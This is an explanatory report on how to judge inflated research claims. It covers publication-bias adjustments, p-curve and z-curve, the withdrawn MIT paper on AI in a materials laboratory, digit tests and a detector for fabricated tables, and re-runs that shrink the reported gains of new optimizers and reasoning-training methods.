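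O'Neill examined 14 of the 39 meta-analyses, so the audit doesn't establish how common each fault is in the other 25. The audit also suggests one reason all 39 were positive. Two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, which would discourage researchers from submitting null or negative results.

### Adjusting for the studies nobody published

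In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses to estimate how much such selection had inflated reported effects. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a 95% credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true average lies in that interval.

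Nobody can see the unpublished studies, so adjusting for them means inferring what is missing from patterns in the published ones. One such pattern is that smaller studies find larger effects, which selection produces because a small study needs a large effect to be significant. Suppose that studies with about 200 students in each group (a standard error of 0.1) find an average effect of 0.3, while studies with about 22 students in each group (a standard error of 0.3) find 0.7. A straight line through these two points falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 reduction in the standard error, so it gives an effect of 0.1 at a standard error of zero, which would require a study of unlimited size.

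The other common pattern is a jump at the significance threshold. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Without selection, results just above 0.05 should be about as common as results just below it. If a literature contains four times as many just below, non-significant results apparently had only a quarter of the chance of being published that significant ones had. A selection model corrects for this by giving each non-significant result four times the weight. For example, if 60 significant results average 0.7 and 20 non-significant ones average 0.1, the plain average is 0.55. Counting the 20 as 80 lowers the average to (60 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.1)/140, or about 0.36.

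These two methods often disagree, and each can be wrong. Small studies sometimes have larger effects for reasons other than bias, perhaps because the researchers delivered the lessons themselves. The straight-line method then lowers the estimate too much. Selection models can go wrong if p-hacking has pushed p-values below 0.05, because they treat those results as properly measured. Analysts therefore often average the estimates from many models, which differ in whether they assume bias and whether they assume a real average effect, and give more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The estimate of 0.196 is an average of this general type.

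Including models that assume no effect in the average pulls the estimate towards zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* makes this criticism of RoBMA, a model-averaging method that Bartoš helped to develop. It argues that an estimate near zero may partly reflect the method's starting assumptions and the weight it gives to an effect of exactly zero. If the ChatGPT re-analysis used a similar procedure, that would explain why its interval begins at precisely 0.000. The estimate of 0.196 would then be a compromise between no average effect and one somewhat larger than 0.196, rather than a precise measurement.

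The adjustment also corrects only for missing studies, not for the students who used ChatGPT in the final test, so 0.196 may still overestimate learning.

The most informative figure in the re-analysis may be its prediction interval, from −1.52 to 1.91. This is the range in which the effect in a new study would probably lie, whereas a credible interval describes only the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, this range implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 between studies, and an effect below zero in roughly four studies out of ten. Part of that spread presumably comes from poor studies and copying errors, since true effects of 1.9 are hardly credible. But with so much variation, an average of either 0.867 or 0.196 is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular classroom. Bartoš and colleagues looked for types of use with consistent benefits and found none.

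Narrower reviews give more modest and more useful answers. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) maintain a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, and its first version found an effect of 0.31 (0.06 to 0.58) across 15 studies. In a Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found mixed effects on learning. They report that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces their work for them, though neither use helps consistently. These findings are consistent with a real benefit, and even 0.31 would be large by Kraft's scale. A reader who had dismissed the whole idea because of the 0.867 might have wrongly doubted the smaller claim too.

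Researchers still report very large effects. *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes*, a meta-analysis for a conference in April 2026, reported an average effect of 0.804, and 2.331 for language skills. An effect of 2.331 would move a student from the middle of the class to the 99th percentile, and it is larger than even the tutoring effect from 1984.

### Ten studies and ten successes

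A simpler method, the excess-significance test, only counts how many studies succeeded, meaning they reached statistical significance. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos introduced it in 2007. The test estimates each study's power, which is its chance of success, and adds up the powers to get the expected number of successes. A standard probability formula then shows how surprising the actual number is.

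If ten studies each have 50% power, about five should succeed. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten successes out of ten are therefore suspicious even if the effect is real. Researchers probably left some failures unpublished or p-hacked them into successes. With 80% power, however, ten out of ten happens 11% of the time, which is not unusual.

The test depends on the studies' power, which depends on the unknown true effect. Analysts often use the average published effect instead. Selection has usually inflated that average through the winner's curse, so the studies look more powerful than they were and their successes less surprising. The test therefore misses many cases of selection.

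This test isn't valid for the 39 positive meta-analyses out of 39, because it requires independent results and these overlap heavily. For example, 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were also in Deng's review.

The individual comparisons are better suited to this check. Among the 28 in Wang and Fan's set that measured learning directly, Lawson and colleagues counted 18 significant results in favour of ChatGPT and one against. If each group had 30 students and the true effect were 0.2 in every comparison, each comparison would have about 12% power. Three or four of the 28 should then have significantly favoured ChatGPT, not 18.

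That calculation is too harsh if the true effects vary as much as the re-analysis suggests, because some would then be big enough for a small study to detect. But variation that large should also produce plenty of significant results against ChatGPT. If the true effects average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.87, there should be about five significant positive results for every three negative ones, almost regardless of group size. Among 19 significant results, about 12 should favour ChatGPT and 7 should go against it. The actual split was 18 to 1, and in Deng's set it was 27 to 2.

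The count shows that something pushed the results in one direction, but not what it was. Unpublished negative results would explain the imbalance, and so would comparisons that gave the ChatGPT group extra help. Studies of ChatGPT may also vary less than the whole collection of AI studies.

### P-curve step by step

P-curve uses the sizes of the significant p-values instead of their number. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced it in 2014 to get around the file drawer, meaning failed studies that go unpublished. They reasoned that if only significant results get published, an analyst can look at those alone and check whether their p-values have the distribution a real effect would produce.

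When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By definition, a p-value of 0.05 or less then has a 5% probability, one of 0.04 or less has a 4% probability, and so on, so each interval of 0.01 contains 1% of the results. If only the results below 0.05 are published, they are still spread evenly, with a fifth of them below 0.01 and half below 0.025.

A real effect moves the whole distribution of results away from zero, and strong results become more common than borderline ones. The p-values then pile up near zero, more steeply as power rises:

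| Power of the studies | Share of significant p-values below 0.01 | Share below 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| No real effect | 20% | 50% |
| 33% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 54% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 89% |

Suppose only one of ten significant results has a p-value below 0.025. If there is no effect, each result is equally likely to fall above or below 0.025, so the probability that at most one of the ten falls below it is 11/1,024, or about 1%. With a real effect and 50% power, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. Neither assumption explains the ten results well.

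Researchers who p-hack tend to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, which explains clusters of p-values just under that threshold. If most of a literature's p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05, that is a reason to distrust it.

The opposite pattern, with nine of the ten p-values below 0.025, is equally unlikely if there is no effect. It suggests that at least some of the studies found a real difference, though not necessarily the one the researchers claim. A p-curve can reveal selective reporting, but it can't show whether a comparison was fair. For example, students who use ChatGPT during the test really do score higher, so studies of them would produce this pattern.

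The analyst must also choose one p-value from each study, the one that tests its main hypothesis. Different choices can give different curves, so the analyst should fix the rule for choosing before looking at the values.

### Is p-curve sound?

The coin-tossing version of p-curve is easy to follow but wastes information, since it treats p-values of 0.024 and 0.0001 alike. The later version divides each p-value by 0.05, converts the result to a z-score (a distance from the average in standard deviations), adds up the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of z-scores.

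In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025), Richard Morey and Clintin Davis-Stober proved that p-curve's tests are inadmissible, meaning that other tests are at least as good in every situation and better in some. They also proved that the tests are not monotonic, so stronger evidence in one study can weaken the combined evidence. They recommended that researchers stop using the tests.

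With p-curve, a slightly weaker result in one study can make the evidence from a whole set of studies look much stronger. Nine studies with p-values of 0.01 give a combined p-value of 0.006, which is strong evidence of a real effect. Adding a tenth study with a p-value of 0.0499 raises the combined value to 0.07, which is not significant. But if the tenth study has a p-value of 0.0501, p-curve leaves it out because it isn't significant, and the combined value stays at 0.006.

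Simonsohn replied on Data Colada, a blog run by the three inventors of p-curve, that the method works in practice and fails only in extreme situations. This is convincing for strong literatures. If nine of ten studies had p-values of 0.001, the tenth would have to match 0.05 to about forty decimal places to overturn them. But if the nine had p-values of 0.01, a single 0.0499 would be enough, and values like that do occur. So his defence seems weakest for middling literatures, where readers would most want a test.

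P-curve can also overestimate power when studies differ a lot, because it produces one estimate for all of them, and a few very strong studies can raise it. This may be why its prediction for the Open Science Collaboration's psychology studies was far too high.

### Z-curve and the studies behind the threshold

Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the Replication Index blog, developed the proposed successor, z-curve, with Jerry Brunner and later with Bartoš. Z-curve converts the significant p-values to z-scores, which lie above 1.96, the z-score for a p-value of 0.05. It then fits a mixture of several bell curves to their distribution, with each curve representing studies of a different power. Because it allows for a mixture, it works better when the studies differ.

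Z-curve estimates two quantities from the mixture. The expected replication rate is the share of significant results that would be significant again in exact repeats. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies run, including unpublished ones, that reached significance. If the discovery rate is 30% and 90% of published results are significant, many nonsignificant results probably went unpublished.

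Critics disputed z-curve in January 2026, and Schimmack defended it. How far a reader can trust the method depends largely on which of its two estimates they want to use, because the expected replication rate is far easier to obtain from significant results than the discovery rate. Suppose researchers run 100 studies with 50% power and publish the 50 that succeed. The discovery rate and the expected replication rate are both 50%. Now suppose they also run 100 studies of effects that don't exist. About five of these succeed by chance, so the literature grows to 55 results. The discovery rate drops to 28%, since 55 of 200 studies succeeded, but the expected replication rate drops only to 46%.

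The two situations differ by five published results out of 55. Z-curve can detect those five only by their tendency to have lower z-scores, and p-hacked results gather in the same region. So its estimate of the replication rate is more reliable than its estimate of how many studies failed, especially in a small literature. But the replication rate applies to exact repeats, and a repeat in another school with another test may well do worse.

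### Which uses survive, and where they don't apply

The p-curve chart, which plots the significant p-values, is still a useful warning sign. If most of them lie just below 0.05, a reader has good reason to be suspicious, even though the formal p-curve test has faults. That test is a poor basis for declaring a literature sound, and p-curve's power estimate is best avoided when the studies differ. Z-curve's replication estimate is a reasonable substitute if there are many independent studies. The excess-significance test can show that a set of studies has more significant results than expected, but not that the effect is absent. Adjustments for publication bias are most useful as a range from several methods, and if every method cuts the estimated effect by half or more, the published average is a bad guide.

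All these methods can be applied to trials of AI in schools or hospitals, which usually report p-values or enough detail to calculate them. Few machine-learning papers can be tested this way, because they typically compare benchmark scores in a table, seldom with a p-value and often without a standard error.

A reader could sometimes calculate the missing p-values from the scores and the number of test items, but that would not solve the problem. P-curve and z-curve work because researchers and journals select results at a known threshold, 0.05. Machine-learning researchers mostly select for beating the previous best score, which may require a lead of ten points or a tenth of a point, so p-values between 0 and 0.05 are no longer spread evenly when there is no real improvement. The results are also rarely independent, since hundreds of papers use the same test items and compare their systems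 with the same rivals. For most machine-learning papers, the surest way to measure how much selection has inflated a gain is to rerun the methods.

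## The withdrawn paper on AI in a materials laboratory

Critics could find the flaws in the ChatGPT meta-analysis because the studies behind it were public. A more celebrated result relied on an unnamed company's records, which other researchers could not inspect. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large US firm gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. The scientists entered the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed recipes for new compounds.

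According to the preprint (an article posted online before peer review), the firm introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and chose at random which of 221 teams got it first. The teams still waiting served as the comparison group. The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes containing new materials. It also reported that the most productive tenth of scientists raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little.

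Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at MIT. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised his paper in the Wall Street Journal. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic" and David Autor said he was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper.

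On 16 May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their concerns to the university, said the same. MIT added that the author was no longer there. It mentioned misconduct but did not describe it, because privacy law and its own policy prohibited it from disclosing the outcome of its review.

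The charge of fabrication therefore comes from others. On the blog The BS Detector, a writer trained in materials science called the work "entirely fraudulent" and thought the data were probably invented, but admitted that a real laboratory might have supplied them. In November 2025, Dugan and Lahart wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the whole study. They also reported that he had told fellow students in a message that the data were real, but that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out.

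### What critics noticed, and when

Some warning signs concern the setting. The BS Detector named only four US firms that might employ over a thousand people on materials discovery (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none fitted the preprint's mix of metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. It also seemed odd that a firm would run such a careful experiment and then give the data to one student instead of publishing the results itself.

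The computer scientist Charles Elkan had similar doubts and emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, according to Dugan and Lahart. He knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, thought the tool was too good for its supposed date, and expected its owner to boast about it. This was a base-rate check that used only the preprint and general knowledge, and it could easily be tested by asking the companies. Corning and 3M later told the Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

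A materials scientist could have seen other signs in the methods on the day of publication. The preprint measured novelty by comparing the positions of atoms in new and known crystals, which is specialist work for an economist working alone. The BS Detector doubted that one similarity scale could cover such different classes of material. It also objected to measuring quality by how close a material came to target values, such as a refractive index, because laboratories often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture. But economists often use crude measures of technical things in honest papers, so this is weaker evidence than the missing firm.

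The BS Detector also found it suspicious that every outcome was so clear. This is the weakest of the three signs. In one of the preprint's robustness checks, the estimates for materials, patents and prototypes are each about 2.5 times their standard error. If the true ratio is 2.5, each outcome has a 71% chance of reaching significance, and all three would do so at least 35% of the time. An excess-significance test would not flag that. A large experiment on a large effect should produce mostly significant results, and authors tend to leave out outcomes that didn't work. The null results are slightly more suspicious, because they appear where the preprint's argument depends on them. For example, confusion about the tool and trust in it were both unrelated to how well scientists judged its suggestions.

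The rest of the evidence relies on hindsight. In late January 2025 Corning complained to a UN agency about the web address corningresearch.com, and the agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Dugan and Lahart later saw a draft from April 2024 with 421 teams instead of 221. Few readers of the preprint could have known either fact. The BS Detector's list is also partly hindsight, since its author had not read the preprint before MIT's statement. Elkan's doubts deserve more weight because he raised them without knowing the outcome.

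### Totals that do not agree

Readers could have found other problems by checking the arithmetic in the preprint's tables. The first wave contained 404 of the 1,018 scientists. But according to a later table, it included 43% of the 447 scientists who answered a survey and 40% of the 571 who didn't. Even if both percentages were rounded up as much as possible, that makes at least 416 people.

The average ages don't fit either. The study included only people who stayed throughout, so their average age at joining cannot change. In the main summary, the scientists average 45.8 years old with 7.1 years at the firm, so they joined at 38.7 on average. The two survey groups combined average 44.7 years old with 9.6 years at the firm, so they joined at 35.1.

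The claimed precision is also hard to believe. Before the tool arrived, the scientists produced about 150 prototypes a year. Over two years, a 17% rise would add about 50 prototypes to a base of 300. If prototypes arrive at random, the standard error of the difference between two such totals is about 26, so the rise could be only about two standard errors from zero. One of the preprint's alternative estimates is 22 standard errors from zero (0.022, with a standard error of 0.001). A single mistyped digit doesn't explain this, because the printed confidence interval matches that standard error.

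The standard errors for all three main outcomes (0.092, 0.022 and 0.010) are also identical under two different statistical methods, which suggests that someone copied a table and didn't update it. Some of the asterisks are wrong too. One estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 has three asterisks, which mark significance at the 1% level, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

Mistakes with asterisks are common in honest work. *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues, 2023) checked 578,132 tests in 3,746 economics articles. Only 0.46% of the tests had a serious mismatch, where the result was significant according to the asterisks but not the numbers, or the reverse. But 31% of the articles contained at least one. A wrong asterisk is therefore weak evidence that data are fabricated. The mismatched totals and the impossible precision would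 have justified asking for the data, but not making an accusation.

### Was 44% outside the known range?

The obvious base-rate check compares the 44% with other measured effects of AI on productivity. Most of the randomised evidence comes from programming, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the main results. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, developers wrote a small web server 56% faster with it. Three later field experiments with 4,867 developers found 26% more completed tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives the gain in weekly pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, at two of the companies.

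METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the trial, in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks from 16 experienced developers' own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.

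Someone who needs 56% less time produces 126% more per hour. The table converts the time measurements into output per hour so that readers can compare them with the other results.

| Study | Outcome | Change in output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | Time per task | −16% |
| METR, second trial, new developers | Time per task | +4% |
| Field experiment at Accenture | Weekly pull requests | +7.5% to +8.7% |
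| METR, second trial, returning developers | Time per task | +22% |
| Field experiment at Microsoft | Weekly pull requests | +12.9% to +21.8% |
| Three field experiments combined | Completed tasks | +26% |
| Toner-Rodgers | Materials discovered | +44% |
| Early Copilot trial | Time to write a web server | +126% |

The 44% figure is higher than any of the field results but well below the early Copilot trial's result. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) estimated an average of 17% across many kinds of work, and 44% is more than twice that.

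Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 16 estimates for programming and found an effect of 0.33 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.58). If the estimates carry roughly equal weight, that margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 among them, so an unusually large effect in one workplace would not be very surprising. Field experiments have still produced conflicting results on whether there is any gain, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own developers. Studies also measure different outcomes. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in this literature, of which a typical study uses five.

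The 44% figure was therefore high but believable, and a check on its size would have missed the problem. Any cutoff low enough to reject it would also have rejected the Copilot trial. Programming is also a poor comparison for a tool that designs compounds, and the preprint was presented as the first causal evidence on AI in real research and development.

The pattern of gains was more unusual than their size. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped novices most. In one study of customer-support agents, it raised productivity by about 14% on average and by 34% for novices. In the preprint, the best scientists gained most. Toner-Rodgers pointed out this contrast himself, and it was part of the paper's appeal.

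### Benford's law and last digits

When researchers cannot see the raw data, they sometimes examine the digits of the published numbers. The best-known method uses Benford's law, which forensic accountants apply to invoices and tax returns. In many collections of numbers, the share that begins with the digit d is

log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
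| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows where the formula comes from. A sum of money that grows by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to go from 100 to 200, but only 1.1 years to go from 900 to 1,000. Its first digit is 1 for 30.1% of the time it takes to grow from 100 to 1,000. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

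The law holds when the numbers span several powers of ten and their logarithms are spread smoothly. City populations and company revenues usually qualify. The law fails when numbers have a narrow range or a fixed ceiling. For instance, nearly all adults' heights in centimetres begin with a 1.

Genuine benchmark percentages depart from Benford's law for the same reason. They cannot exceed 100, and developers mostly report benchmarks on which their models do fairly well. Suppose a table contains 20 scores between 60% and 95%. Every score begins with 6, 7, 8 or 9, but under Benford's law only 22% of numbers would. If the law applied, the chance of all 20 scores beginning with one of those digits would be less than one in ten trillion.

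Last-digit tests work on data with less spread. If measurements have several digits and vary by much more than the last digit can account for, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time. Someone making up numbers may avoid 0 and 5 because they look too round. The test doesn't work if people round their measurements or if only some values are possible. For example, single-run SWE-bench Verified scores all end in an even digit, so an honest table of them would look heavily manipulated.

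Both tests also need a lot of numbers. The usual chi-square test compares the observed count of each digit with the expected count, and a common rule of thumb is that each digit should have an expected count of at least five. That means 50 numbers for last digits and about 110 for Benford's law, because 9 is so rare as a first digit. Detecting subtle invention takes more. If a forger uses 0 and 5 half as often as they should occur, a last-digit test needs about 250 independent numbers for an 80% chance of detecting this, or about 125 if the analyst decided beforehand to look only at 0 and 5.

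### Three papers out of a hundred

In *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023) applied a version of Benford's law to averages, standard deviations and regression coefficients in 100 papers from ten leading economics journals. They reported manipulation in 3% of the papers "with a 96% confidence level".

That sounds as if each flagged paper were 96% certain to contain manipulation, but the figure means something else. The method calculates a p-value for the mismatch between the observed and expected distributions and subtracts it from one. A score of 96% therefore corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.04, which honest papers would reach 4% of the time. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky also gave results for other thresholds:

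| Stated confidence | Papers flagged | Flags expected from 100 honest papers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 10 |
| 92% | 8 | 8 |
| 94% | 6 | 6 |
| 96% | 3 | 4 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 |

The number of flags is almost exactly what chance would produce if nobody had manipulated anything. The expected numbers are approximate, because the method also rescales the scores and averages them over several tests, and Lazebnik and Gorlitsky did not measure how often it flags papers known to be free of manipulation.

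Lazebnik and Gorlitsky tested the method on 100 public datasets, half of which they had altered by adding random noise. The method wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 clean datasets and missed 14 of the 50 altered ones. If it did equally well on papers and 2% of papers contained manipulated results, a flag would raise the probability of manipulation from 2% to just under 10%. Real manipulation may also look quite different from added noise. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky describe a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and acknowledge that honest results may not follow Benford's law.

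### Tables written by language models

Language models can now write a whole fake paper, including its tables. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector for fake tables in natural language processing papers. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers without running any experiments, basing each on real abstracts about a related topic, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers written by people. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables did only moderately better than guessing.

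TAB-AUDIT separates each table into its words and its digits, and a small language model measures how predictable each part is. The fabricated tables had ordinary headings and row labels, but their digits were unusually hard to predict compared with their words. The tables were also too tidy, with more repeated values, more neatly sorted columns and fewer decimal places. The detector combines these features and takes the median over all the tables in a paper to give the paper a single score.

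Huang and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. On new test papers, it caught 93% of those written by GPT-4o but only 22% of those written by the newer GPT-5.2, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of human papers in both cases. If 20 papers in 1,000 were fabricated, it would wrongly flag about 53 of the 980 honest ones. A flagged paper would then have a 26% chance of being fabricated if the forgers used GPT-4o, and about 8% if they used GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for choosing which papers people should examine. Its error rates don't apply to economics papers, where tables look different.

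### Could digit tests have caught the materials paper?

A digit test would probably not have worked on the preprint. Its regression tables contain about 130 estimates and standard errors, which looks like almost enough, but many of them are repeated estimates of the same few effects. Of the ten estimates of extra materials that come from linear methods, seven begin with a 2 and three with a 1. An honest researcher who analysed one dataset in ten ways would get a similar pattern. Many of the standard errors have only one digit after the leading zeros, so a last-digit test would not work on them either.

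The underlying data would have provided far more numbers to test. The preprint describes 1.6 million entries in the scientists' activity logs, as well as measurements of each material's properties. A last-digit test would not suit the logged durations, because people round their hours, but on the property measurements it might have exposed values typed in by hand. It would not have exposed values from a computer simulation, because a random number generator produces each last digit about equally often. For anyone who had only the summary tables, adding up the group sizes and asking a few companies whether they had run the experiment were better checks than any digit test.

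## New training methods whose gains shrink when others re-run them

Many machine-learning experiments need only computers, public data and a description of the method, so other researchers can re-run them. Outsiders could not do this with the experiment in the materials laboratory, which needed a thousand scientists and a willing company. Results from teams that have re-run many machine-learning methods at once provide base rates for judging a new one.

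### Optimizers measured against an untuned rival

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a language model's parameters (the numbers it learns) after each batch of training text. Most developers use one called AdamW. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, made up over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, so an optimizer twice as fast would nearly halve the total. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten proposed replacements for AdamW. The inventors of nine of them had claimed that their optimizer was at least twice as fast as AdamW.

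Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also on larger amounts, up to eight times as many. They tuned each optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. To do this, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated the process until no change did.

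Speedup here is the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount a rival method needs. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, if AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the rival needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
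| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars and Cautious | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not measured |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup | not measured |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4 at any size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the models trained with Muon had a slightly lower loss than those trained with AdamW but did no better on ten standard tests, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%.

The main cause was poor tuning of AdamW, the optimizer used for comparison. Several of the papers had trained it with settings copied from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast as AdamW while being no better than AdamW with a suitable learning rate. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best weight decay is about 0.1 for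 AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer.

Some papers had also compared optimizers partway through training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as it falls. The inventors of Soap had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

### Does the advantage disappear in larger models?

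Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is much less secure than their finding about weak comparisons. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon and Soap stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used a formula to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as the models grew. When they left these settings unchanged, the speedup quickly vanished.

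Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If loss is proportional to computing power to the power −0.05, as some estimates suggest, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computing power. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues had to predict the best settings from smaller models, and they checked these predictions with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been slightly off. On the other hand, Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, so their result doesn't show what happens with more data.

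Later work supports parts of both results. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports a speedup of about 1.1x for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2x to 1.3x for a modified version. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, close to the size at which ordinary Muon had been expected to fall behind, although the researchers chose the settings for that comparison by hand.

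The winner also depends on what the researchers hold equal:

- **Data or time:** In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. On equal training time AdamW won for language models, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of the time. The models were small and ran on a single chip, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got this overhead below 10%.
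- **Batch size:** Muon copes better than AdamW when each adjustment uses a large batch of text, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026).
- **Further training:** Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that after enough pretraining data, AdamW models did better than Muon models once both had received further training for particular tasks.

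A fair estimate for a new optimizer reported to be twice as fast is therefore a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times if it resembles Muon or Soap, and less if it doesn't. Rejecting all such claims would have meant wrongly dismissing Muon. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, trained it with a variant of Muon.

### Thirty questions and the best of five runs

In the next case, luck matters more than tuning. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many groups tried to improve small open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and training rewards the correct ones. They often tested the resulting models on a 30-question version of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

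Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested these models with the same software and hardware in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. A model picks its words partly at random, so its score changes from run to run. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the starting point for many of the new methods, averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of this model would typically differ by about 7 points, or two questions on the test.

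Reporting the best run makes this worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true average:

| Runs | Best run above the average, in standard deviations | In points, if runs vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |

A developer who runs an unchanged model five times and reports the best score would therefore report a gain of about 6 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's runs varied by only 0.3 points, so reporting the best of five would add less than half a point.

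Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run error from 4.8 points to 1.5, which is why Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. The average still depends on which 30 questions were on the exam. The usual standard error formula covers both sources of error and gives 8.3 points for one run scoring 28.7%. Averaging ten runs lowers that only to about 7. Even when two models are tested on the same exam, a method can suit one year's questions better than another's.

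The 2025 exam offered fresh questions. The table gives the average gain of seven reinforcement-learning methods over DeepSeek's small model in the re-test.

| Method | Gain on the 2024 exam (points) | Gain on the 2025 exam (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 |
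| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 |

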